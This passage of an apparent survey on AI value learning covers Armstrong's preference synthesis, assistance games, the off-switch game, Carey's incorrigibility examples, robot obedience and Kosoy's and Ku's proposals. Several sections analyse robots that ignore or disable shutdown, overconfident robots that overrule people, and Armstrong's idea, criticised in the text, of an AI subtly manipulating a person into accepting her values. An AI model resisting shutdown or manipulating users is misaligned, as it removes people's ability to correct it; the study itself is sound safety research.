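Armstrong aims for an adequate result, and thinks that looking for an elegant one could be dangerous. It is easy to make a set of preferences consistent by throwing most of them away, since someone who wants nothing at all is perfectly consistent. If making their preferences consistent left very different people with the same tidy values, he would take this as a sign that the process had discarded most of what they started with. He distrusts schemes in which people repeatedly idealise themselves for the same reason.

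In the discussion of *A theory of human values*, Armstrong imagined showing his method's output to the philosopher William MacAskill. He expected MacAskill to see why someone had built it that way, but to find it somewhat ad hoc and not quite how he would have put it together.

A real AI could only approximate this procedure, which calls for millions of answers to questions that nobody will ever ask. Armstrong concedes that the approximate utility function would probably differ greatly from the ideal one, but argues that it would still avoid terrible outcomes. For example, we can see at once that people don't want an AI to end all human contact because contact sometimes hurts, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. He made a related point to the Future of Life Institute about two theories of ethics, one that aims for the greatest total happiness and one that aims for the highest average.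 A powerful AI might create very different worlds if it weighted them 45 to 55 instead of 50 to 50. But few people know their own weighting to within five points, so if one of these worlds is acceptable to them, the other should be too.

One reader objected that if the AI and the synthesis algorithm are separate, the AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is good. The algorithm might produce a terrible utility function, and a highly intelligent AI would then pursue it effectively, even while understanding that people would hate the result. Armstrong clarified that he was assuming the ideal procedure was a good definition of human preferences, and that the AI would use its intelligence to approximate that definition. When the reader asked how anyone could be confident in the definition, Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda and said that more research was needed.

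The clarification helps, but the argument now covers only mistakes in the approximation. It doesn't apply if the definition is wrong or if the programmers fail to get the AI to use it. It also assumes that people could recognise any disaster they saw coming. Armstrong thinks they could, partly because his procedure avoids unfamiliar situations.

Armstrong estimated a 10% chance, or a little more, that this approach would lead to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. In 2019 he saw many gaps in the implementation but no large ones in the concept. He added that the researchers at Dartmouth in the 1950s, who expected to make great progress on AI in a single summer, could have said the same.

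He gives the higher figure because he believes other approaches need part of the same work. For example, an AI designed to have little impact on the world must know that a nuclear war is a large impact and switching on an orange light is a small one, even though the physical effects of both spread for ever. The AI needs some human preferences to tell them apart, but only the ones that nearly everybody shares, which should be much easier to supply than a full account of Alice's preferences.

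### Nothing to check the answer against

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argued that the utility function doesn't exist inside the person. In his view, humans are collections of atoms, and they have preferences only when somebody describes them with a simplified model. Once designers have chosen a model of the human and a method of learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" to compare the AI's answer with. He thought the goal should be to model people as they want to be modelled, and found this liberating, although he worried about having to explain it to the public.

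Armstrong mostly agreed, and said this was one reason he writes of *synthesising* a utility function rather than learning one. He suggested telling people that they have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. But Armstrong still treats each partial preference as a fact about a brain, which an AI can get wrong. If Steiner is right, partial preferences also depend on the model someone uses to describe that brain. Researchers could still test whether a description predicts what Alice thinks and says, but several descriptions might pass.

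Armstrong had two main worries about the proposal. One was that people might refuse the result. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expects most people to reject any account of their values that a computer gives them, whatever it contains, because they dislike having their values decided for them. He considers this a perfectly reasonable meta-preference but has no way to include it, since using any method to decide people's values would violate it. His other worry was that people want to keep improving morally, and he couldn't say how a fixed utility function would allow for this or how to distinguish improvement from random drift.

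Armstrong considered letting the person help build the utility function, so that she would be more likely to accept it. He also suggested that if the result was known to be fairly safe, we might want the AI to manipulate her subtly into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change it, since she would trust the system less if she found out about the manipulation. The reader's suggestion seems better. The procedure is carefully designed to avoid influencing people while it asks them questions, and manipulating them at the end would make their agreement worthless as a check.

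### What came of the proposal

Armstrong followed the agenda with a series of toy models, small artificial cases in which he could carry out the steps by hand. *Full toy model for preference learning* takes a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences and combines them into one utility function. Working through it made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's. The model covers almost all of his method for combining preferences and using the result. It doesn't cover how to find the preferences in a brain, although Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that this was the more important half of the project.

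In *Toy model #6*, Armstrong gave reasoning a larger role than it had in the agenda, which treated it as one more meta-preference about how to resolve conflicts. In the new model, the person hears an explanation of a contradiction and gives her verdict, but the verdict can depend on how the explanation is worded, much as the survey answers depended on the order of the questions.

He also tried the process on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. He thought *Revenge of the Sith* was decent and wanted to rank it higher than the other two prequels suggested, but it lost every comparison with a film outside the prequel trilogy. He also wanted to avoid circular rankings and use criteria he could defend, so he gave up on ranking it higher. He concluded that his ranking hadn't existed until he made it, and that it could have come out differently. This supports his view that people construct many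 of their preferences when someone asks for them. It also shows how much work it took one person, with full access to his own mental models, to combine a few opinions about films.

Armstrong's later paper with Gorman, which included the simulated video recommender, again discussed the dangers of learning from behaviour and the need for normative assumptions. He also went on to study how an AI should extend a concept to situations where its usual features no longer occur together, which he calls concept extrapolation. Wei Dai had raised this difficulty about consciousness, and Armstrong had told the Future of Life Institute that gaps in people's values would be harder to deal with than contradictions, changes of mind or manipulation.

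## Assistance games, in which the AI infers preferences while it helps

Armstrong's procedure works out what Alice wants before an AI acts on it. In an *assistance game*, the AI starts helping before it knows what she wants and learns from her behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game to fix two flaws in ordinary IRL. A robot that adopts the reward function it infers might try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should get coffee for the person. Ordinary IRL also assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

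### The rules of the game

The players are a human and a robot, which can be any AI system. The game has these parts:

- states $s$, which both players see;
- actions $a^H$ for the human and $a^R$ for the robot;
- transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$;
- a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants, and a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$;
- a distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over starting states and values of $\theta$, and a discount factor $\gamma$.

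Chance draws $\theta$ at the start. Only the human sees it, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step they choose their actions, see what the other did, and earn the same reward. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, since both can increase the reward they share.

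Planning for two agents with different private information is usually extremely hard, and general methods need time that grows doubly exponentially. In this game, $\theta$ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible $\theta$. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent who can't see part of the state. With 100 states and ten possible values of $\theta$, the POMDP has only 1,000 hidden states. To play optimally, the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, not the whole history.

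The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. If the human has five actions and $\theta$ has ten possible values, there are $5^{10}$ rules, or nearly ten million. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human has full information to make the problem easier by an exponential factor. Their method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

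### Why a person should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would have a reason to make one of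 each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

A person who understands how a robot learns may have good reason to violate its assumption that she is simply acting well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simulation where a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The robot learned by maximum entropy IRL. In one version, the human went straight to the best square and stayed there. In the other, she acted as a teacher, giving up some reward so that her route better reflected her preferences as a whole, for example by visiting both of the good areas on the map. Over 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features, the robot lost significantly less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the other human, and it estimated the rewards more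 accurately.

The teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise, because perfect behaviour and random behaviour each look the same under many different reward functions. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, and real people often don't know this.

### Why uncertainty makes the AI defer

A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an assistance game can give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

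Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a faultless human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a human who errs with probability $e$ | $10(1-e)$ | $-10e$ | $6-10e$ |

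Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 4 more than acting, because she stops the robot exactly when it would do harm. If she errs with probability $e$, deferring is better than acting only when $e$ is below 0.4. The action also has a 0.4 probability of being bad, so in this example the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

The robot must also believe that the human's decision depends on what is good for her. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, it would learn nothing from her decision and would never gain by waiting for it.

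Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case where the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{she overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should therefore not offer the child an off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and it would learn almost nothing from the child's decision.

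A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want isn't much help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty lowers the value it can provide, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the AI thinks it has learned enough

The robot has less reason to defer as it learns. If it becomes 99% sure that its action is good, it will defer in the example above only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Even if the human never errs, the gain from deferring when $\mu$ is 2 falls from about 3.1 when $\sigma$ is 10 to less than 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 1, so even a very small loss from waiting would outweigh it.

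This is fine if the robot has learned what the human wants. A robot that is right 99% of the time should overrule someone who is wrong 5% of the time, if the stakes are the same in each case. But the robot may overestimate how much it knows. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.99, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot acts at once, which is worth 2 on average, although deferring would have been worth 5.5. The human can't correct this mistake with the switch, because the robot doesn't give her the chance to use it.

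The off-switch game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether it should be off.

### Obedience to imperfect people

A robot that infers what people want will sometimes disobey them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a human who gives an order at each step and a robot that may follow it or do something else. They proved that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of her preferences as by following every order, and strictly better unless she is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually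 gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

The result depends on the model being correct. A wrong value of $\beta$ again does no harm if the robot picks the preferences that make Alice's orders most likely. It is a bigger problem if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the model assumes that slices of cake differ only in size, and that each extra gram adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value. Alice asks for the medium slice because it is the one with a cherry on top. Under this model, the largest slice is best if she likes bigger slices, and the smallest is best if she likes smaller ones. The medium slice is never best, so the robot never follows her order.

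In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that ignored relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still achieved the largest possible gain. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. At first it follows every order, and after each one it checks whether it could explain that order taken alone. If it often can't, as with the medium slice, it goes on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

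### A mistake in the assumptions

Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that this kind of check can fail too. Suppose the assistant can't tell decaffeinated coffee from ordinary coffee and always makes the ordinary kind. Alice always orders decaf, and the assistant always correctly predicts that she will order "coffee". It passes the check but serves her the wrong drink every day. In Carey's example, the robot confuses shutting down with another action, so it can end up permanently ignoring shutdown orders.

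His main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, which makes the robot think the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot still doesn't know $\theta$, but it prefers the risky action either way, so the human's orders don't change what it does. In 5% of cases, she loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the average is negative however she behaves. Giving the robot the option to shut down on her command doesn't help, because it thinks carrying on is better.

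Carey then adds a shutdown command that the robot has to obey, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which the command applies. If it can, it will, because people sometimes press the button by mistake. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so it does nothing useful. Carey also tried giving the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward even slightly.

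Carey says that a wrong prior leads to the same problems. This is especially clear when the prior gives the true reward function zero probability, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero stays zero no matter what the human does. The deference theorems are correct, but they assume that the robot's prior and its list of possible reward functions contain no errors. The theorems on misspecified human models give little reason to expect such accuracy from a system meant to cover everything people care about. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, so Carey seems right that it shouldn't depend on the part of the system that may contain the mistake. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a robot with no incentive to remove it. He thought it was feasible to design such a robot as an assistance-game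 player, but he didn't provide a design.

### Whether there is a utility function to learn

The robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but it assumes that some $\theta$ describes the human. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about *which* utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one at all. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he appeals to incommensurable values, an idea he takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If Berlin is right, the robot is trying to infer a utility function that doesn't exist. Spizzirri considers the assumption that people have a utility function to be a claim about what matters, which designers present as a modelling choice.

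One response is to keep the assistance game but drop the assumption. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that the human should be able to say that she can't compare two options. They represent her preferences with several utility functions. In one of their examples, she has two functions. One option scores 9.1 and 8.88 on them, and another scores 9.47 and 3.05. Neither option is better on both functions, so she keeps both options. A third option scores 7.25 and 1.79, which is worse than the other two on both functions, so she rejects it.

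Forcing Alice to choose can make her look irrational. If her assistant keeps asking her to choose between the job abroad and staying near her mother, she may pick the job on Monday and her mother on Tuesday. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function has to treat the change as a mistake. If it concludes that she errs more than 40% of the time, then in the off-switch example it should stop asking her and act, even though she has good reason to hesitate over this kind of question.

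Spizzirri thinks that keeping several utility functions only postpones the problem, because the AI must eventually act. It can weigh the functions against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person, and he says that asking every time isn't practical. That is a fair objection for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. But few of those decisions will involve a conflict as deep as Alice's choice between her mother and a career, and asking about those few seems manageable. Spizzirri proposes instead a system that keeps revising the concepts it uses to understand values as it deals with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one.

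Benavoli and colleagues also propose that a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over the robot's other tasks. This might protect against an error like the one Carey describes, since even a task the robot wrongly valued at 54 could not outweigh the instruction. But it works only if the robot recognises the instruction, and the robot that confused two kinds of coffee might not.

### Making the game solvable

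For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero and applied it to a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AssistanceZero and Malik and colleagues' method both perform well in experiments, but that neither showed how to learn such games with a guarantee of success.

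Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide a guarantee for a simpler, repeated game. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees what she wants this time and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. A pair of policies consists of her rule for turning wants into actions and the assistant's rule for turning her actions into responses. With ten possible wants, five human actions and five responses, there are already $5^{15}$ such pairs, or about 30 billion. The new algorithms run in a practical amount of time and guarantee that

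$$\text{total reward}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\times\text{reward of the best fixed pair}\;-\;\text{a shortfall}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate from earlier, so $1-1/e$ is about 63%. The shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the players agree on a code in advance. When the number of rounds $T$ increases 10,000-fold, the bound on the shortfall per round shrinks about 10-fold without the code and 100-fold with it.

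Each human action is a signal that the assistant answers with one fixed response, and the human uses whichever signal suits her best that day. A new response helps less if the existing ones already cover most of what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to find a good pair without checking every pair. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than $1-1/e$, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the hardest games, and ordinary ones may allow much better results.

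The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a demanding algorithm, in which she repeatedly computes a good pair of policies from her past wants and plays her half of the pair. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, so somebody has to tell it truthfully how well it did. If Alice rated her evenings while standing at the bakery door, the assistant would learn to satisfy the preferences she has there.

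Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single human action is enough to reveal the goal. In their example, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that someone who wants B picks at random between the two positions. If it gave A a probability of $b$ beforehand, then after seeing a block at the side it gives A a probability of

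$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot builds B. It would also build B if the person put the block on top. A person who wants A therefore can't get it whenever $b$ is below one third, however rational the robot thinks she is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that the human chooses her action to inform an ordinary robot. If she wanted B, she would put the block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. They prove that in games where each goal leads to a different action in this way, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy for the whole game. The method couldn't work with three goals and only two actions.

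It can also backfire if the person isn't trying to teach. Suppose $b$ is 0.25, and people who want B put the block in either position without thinking about the robot. The new robot builds the wrong shape for half of them, which is 37.5% of the time overall. The ordinary robot is wrong only for people who want A, which is 25% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control whether or not the assumption is accurate. That is true for someone who knows how the robot interprets her, but a first-time user would do better with the ordinary one.

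### The part that people still have to supply

In an assistance game, the AI can infer preferences and decide when to ask a question or defer. But people must still supply the model of human behavior, because an action reveals what someone wants only if she chose it at least somewhat rationally, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out. People must also supply the list of possible reward functions and the prior over them, which caused the trouble in Carey's examples.

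Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to the game. Alice's behaviour would still be consistent with her having the opposite preferences and always doing what is worst for her. In the off-switch example, her error rate would then be 100%, and deferring to her would be worth −4. So a robot defers to her partly because somebody told it that she usually presses the switch for good reasons.

The same kind of assumption determines what the assistant does about the cake. Suppose it is considering taking Alice home by the longer route, with the same odds and values as before. If its designer has specified that she errs 5% of the time at noon and 90% of the time at the bakery door, deferring to her is worth 5.5 at noon and −3 at the door, while acting without asking is worth 2. The assistant will therefore let her decide at noon and overrule her at the door. If the designer had swapped the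 two error rates, it would do the reverse.

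## Proposals that give the AI only a definition of what to infer

In an assistance game, people supply the possible reward functions and a model of how the human behaves. Some researchers have proposed leaving even these to the AI. People would define "what this person wants", or what she would want after more thought, and the AI would work out what satisfies the definition. The definition can involve calculations that no computer could finish, because the AI only has to estimate the result. Nobody has built any of these systems.

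In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main argument for delegating this much. A superintelligent AI would probably be right more often than its designers, so they should leave it as much of the reasoning as they can. But they can't leave it everything, because an instruction such as "be nice" gives the AI nothing to work out until somebody has defined "nice".

### Finding the user

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance* (PreDCA) in 2022. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. Under each hypothesis, it looks for the agents that caused the AI to exist, decides which of them is its user, and infers that user's utility function. It then picks the policy that does best by these utility functions, averaged over the hypotheses.

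The mathematics comes from a theory called infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it deals with learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Roughly, such a learner keeps a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel apply the theory to an AI that is part of the universe it reasons about. They define the universe as running a program if, roughly, the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit 70% of the time if the output is 1 and 40% of the time if it is 0. The probability that the universe is running the program is then at least 0.3, the difference between the two. A person also counts as a program in this sense, with her perceptions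 as input and her actions as output.

An agent is a *precursor* of the AI if it could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Precursors include the programmers, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, so the AI has to classify the precursors and pick out the humans. The AI considers the user only as she was before it started running, so it gains nothing by changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. One of Armstrong's worries about his own procedure was that the AI would change preferences in this way.

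### Scoring a utility function

To infer what Alice wants, the AI compares her policy $\pi_A$ with policies drawn at random from some distribution $\xi$. The probability of a utility function $U$ is

$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\pi)\ge U(\pi_A)\big]}.$$

$K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$, so the numerator is the usual simplicity prior. The denominator is the probability that a random policy scores at least as high on $U$ as Alice does. A utility function is probable if it is simple and Alice is unusually good at satisfying it. The base-2 logarithm of the fraction gives each utility function a score in bits.

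For example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe Alice's policy and 200 bits to describe a sensible utility function that covers cake, sleep and the other things she cares about. The random policies are also drawn from a simplicity prior, and one in $2^{500}$ of them scores as well as Alice on that utility function. The table compares this function with the three degenerate explanations from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. All the numbers are invented.

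| Utility function | Bits to describe it | Chance that a random policy does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 200 | $2^{-500}$ | 300 |
| Zero for everything | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Sensible, but negated | 205 | almost 1 | −205 |
| 1 for doing exactly what Alice does, otherwise 0 | 1,005 | $2^{-1000}$ | −5 |

The zero function scores badly because every policy does equally well by it, and the negated function scores badly because Alice is terrible at satisfying it. The scoring assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want. If Alice always chose what she hates, the AI would be extremely confident of the wrong answer.

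Whether the proposal excludes the function that rewards whatever Alice does depends on how the AI draws random policies. Under a simplicity prior, the chance of drawing her exact policy is about $2^{-1000}$, which cancels out the bits needed to describe the function. If the AI instead tossed a coin for each of 10,000 yes-or-no choices, the chance would be $2^{-10000}$, and the function would score 8,995. It would then outscore any sensible function that Alice satisfies well but far from perfectly. An early reader of the proposal pointed out this danger. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which avoids it.

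In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. But her formula doesn't contradict their theorem, because it adds the normative assumption that people are better than chance at satisfying their own preferences. This assumption is weak, and nearly everyone would accept it.

The formula may still give the wrong answer about cake. Suppose one utility function values Alice's health the same way everywhere, which explains why she goes to the dentist but makes buying cake a mistake. Another adds an exception for the bakery, which takes 30 more bits to describe. The AI will prefer the second function only if the exception makes a random policy at least $2^{30}$ times less likely to do as well as Alice. So the formula treats a lapse as a mistake if describing it as a preference would take too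 many bits, and the number of bits depends partly on the programming language. A bias that affects all her decisions, such as counting all later harm at half its size, might take so few bits to describe that the formula treats it as a preference.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that a very capable agent can have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that tries every policy and keeps the best is only slightly longer than the utility function it maximises. If the search takes 50 bits and the sensible function takes 200, then a 250-bit program satisfies that function at least as well as Alice does. A random policy therefore matches her with probability at least about $2^{-250}$, so the sensible function can't score more than about 50. Kosoy agreed that the version with unlimited computing power could only be a toy model. She wants a measure of complexity that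 also counts how long a program takes to run, so that exhaustive search would count as complex. The table's score of 300 is possible only with a measure like that.

Kosoy also conjectured that if the same ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, the two functions must agree about similar histories, apart from scale and a constant. Another reader pointed out that changing the utility of a situation the policy never leads to alters the utility function but not the best policy. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and proposed some ways to repair it. Ordinary IRL has the same ambiguity about places a person never visits.

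Another difficulty is that people choose imperfectly. Kosoy expects that an AI could infer a person's utility function almost perfectly only if the person already chose almost perfectly, and such a person would gain little from the AI's help. For everyone else, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of the AI pursuing it more effectively than they could. Kosoy hopes that an AI with far more computing power could help anyway, but this needs a proof, because a more powerful AI would also pursue the mistaken parts of the function more effectively.

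### Impostors, lock-in and training

PreDCA also has to stop the AI from identifying the wrong user. Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligence called Mu, in a hypothetical universe, that simulates the surroundings of an AI called Kappa. Kappa prefers simple hypotheses, and a simulation built around Kappa may be simpler to describe, from its point of view, than a universe in which it has no special place. If Kappa becomes convinced that it is in the simulation, Mu can get it to do something irreversible that benefits Mu. With PreDCA, Kappa might even conclude that Mu is its creator and adopt Mu's utility function. The original proposal therefore discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

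A published critique argued that this filter won't work, because an impostor could be as similar to a human as it needs to be, and the AI has to search an enormous number of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that a convincing simulation must reproduce everything the AI can observe, including the user's reactions to the AI, so an impostor can't weaken the connection between the AI and the real user. The AI can count as its user any agent whose connection to it is close enough, and discard hypotheses with no such agent or more than one. She added that cryptographic protocols can resist every attack in a vast space, provided their assumptions hold. She acknowledged that a simulation might contain a copy of the user too rough for the AI to recognise as an agent. She hopes to turn this defence into a theorem.

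The critique also objected that the AI would lock in its user's present values, including quirks of her civilisation that people might later outgrow. Kosoy doesn't consider this a meaningful concern, because if someone wants humanity's values to keep developing, her utility function includes that wish. This is a good reply if the AI infers the wish correctly. But the AI would have to infer it from her policy, and most people rarely do anything that depends on how they want ethics to develop over the next thousand years.

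PreDCA also requires an AI whose actions all follow from explicit hypotheses about the world. The critic suggested that a system trained by realistic methods could develop unwanted goals in the shortcuts it uses to update its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm that researchers could prove, or at least confidently conjecture, converges on the right hypothesis. She believes deep learning has guarantees of some kind but that nobody knows what they are. Before anyone could use the protocol, researchers would have to find and modify those guarantees or invent a different algorithm.

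Kosoy herself lists the lack of deference as a weakness. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its user, it defers to that user only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Similarly, an overconfident robot in the off-switch game had no reason to wait for the human.

### Kosoy's later versions

Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation in 2023 and later Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that is switched on in a room with its user. She can see everything it outputs, and it can watch her through a camera, so the two form a fast causal loop that the AI shares with no other agent. The new version uses this loop to identify her, without sorting through all the AI's precursors. The designers must make sure that nothing else in the room qualifies as an agent.

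If several hypotheses about the user remain, the AI averages over them in the simplest version. In a more elaborate version, the AI also infers what each possible user believes and applies *Nash bargaining*. It picks the policy that maximises the product of the possible users' gains over a fallback policy, so even a user the AI considers unlikely has some influence.

The revised protocol might also use a person's thoughts as evidence. Kosoy suspects that it would treat some of Alice's thoughts as inputs and outputs, as if she were sending calculations to a computer in her head and reading the results. The protocol could then distinguish the poker player who wants to win from the one who wants to lose, even if both call the same bet.

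The original theory also required that running more computations never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe would be the worst possible outcome. When a reader asked how the theory could describe people, who can imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy said she didn't know. She has since added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reporting a "seemingly satisfactory solution". The protocol as a whole was still informal in 2023.

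### Reading a person's norms from her brain

June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) describes MetaEthical AI, a proposal that assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm whose structure matches the brain's causal processes and which compresses the person's behaviour as much as possible. It also favours charitable interpretations, which make the person's beliefs and choices more reasonable.

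Requiring the algorithm to match Alice's brain should exclude a reward function that rewards whatever she does, because nothing in her brain corresponds to it. The requirement doesn't exclude the negation of her preferences, because swapping the labels "better" and "worse" throughout the algorithm leaves its causal structure the same and hardly changes its length. Only charity can rule out the negated preferences, so charity is the normative assumption here.

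The decision algorithm also includes the norms Alice uses to decide what to value and how to make decisions. The AI works out what those norms imply and acts on the result instead of her current wants. If one norm is that calm judgements should override cravings, the AI will conclude that she shouldn't buy the cake. Meta-preferences play a similar role in Armstrong's synthesis, but he supplies the initial method for combining preferences himself, while Ku wants the AI to find as much of it as possible in the person's mind.

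Ku doesn't trust anyone's present morality enough to give it to a superintelligence. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku observes that even the most virtuous people in history turn out to have had glaring moral flaws. Ku also takes seriously the worry that an AI with a built-in theory of ethics would be brittle, and suggests checking whether the theory matches people's concept of "ought". But that check would rely on the same account of how brains represent concepts, so it could miss a mistake in that account.

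Ku first released the theory as set-theoretic code, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* announces a more readable outline. The formalisation is unusually complete, but nobody could run the code because it takes a perfect model of the world as input.

### What people would want after more thought

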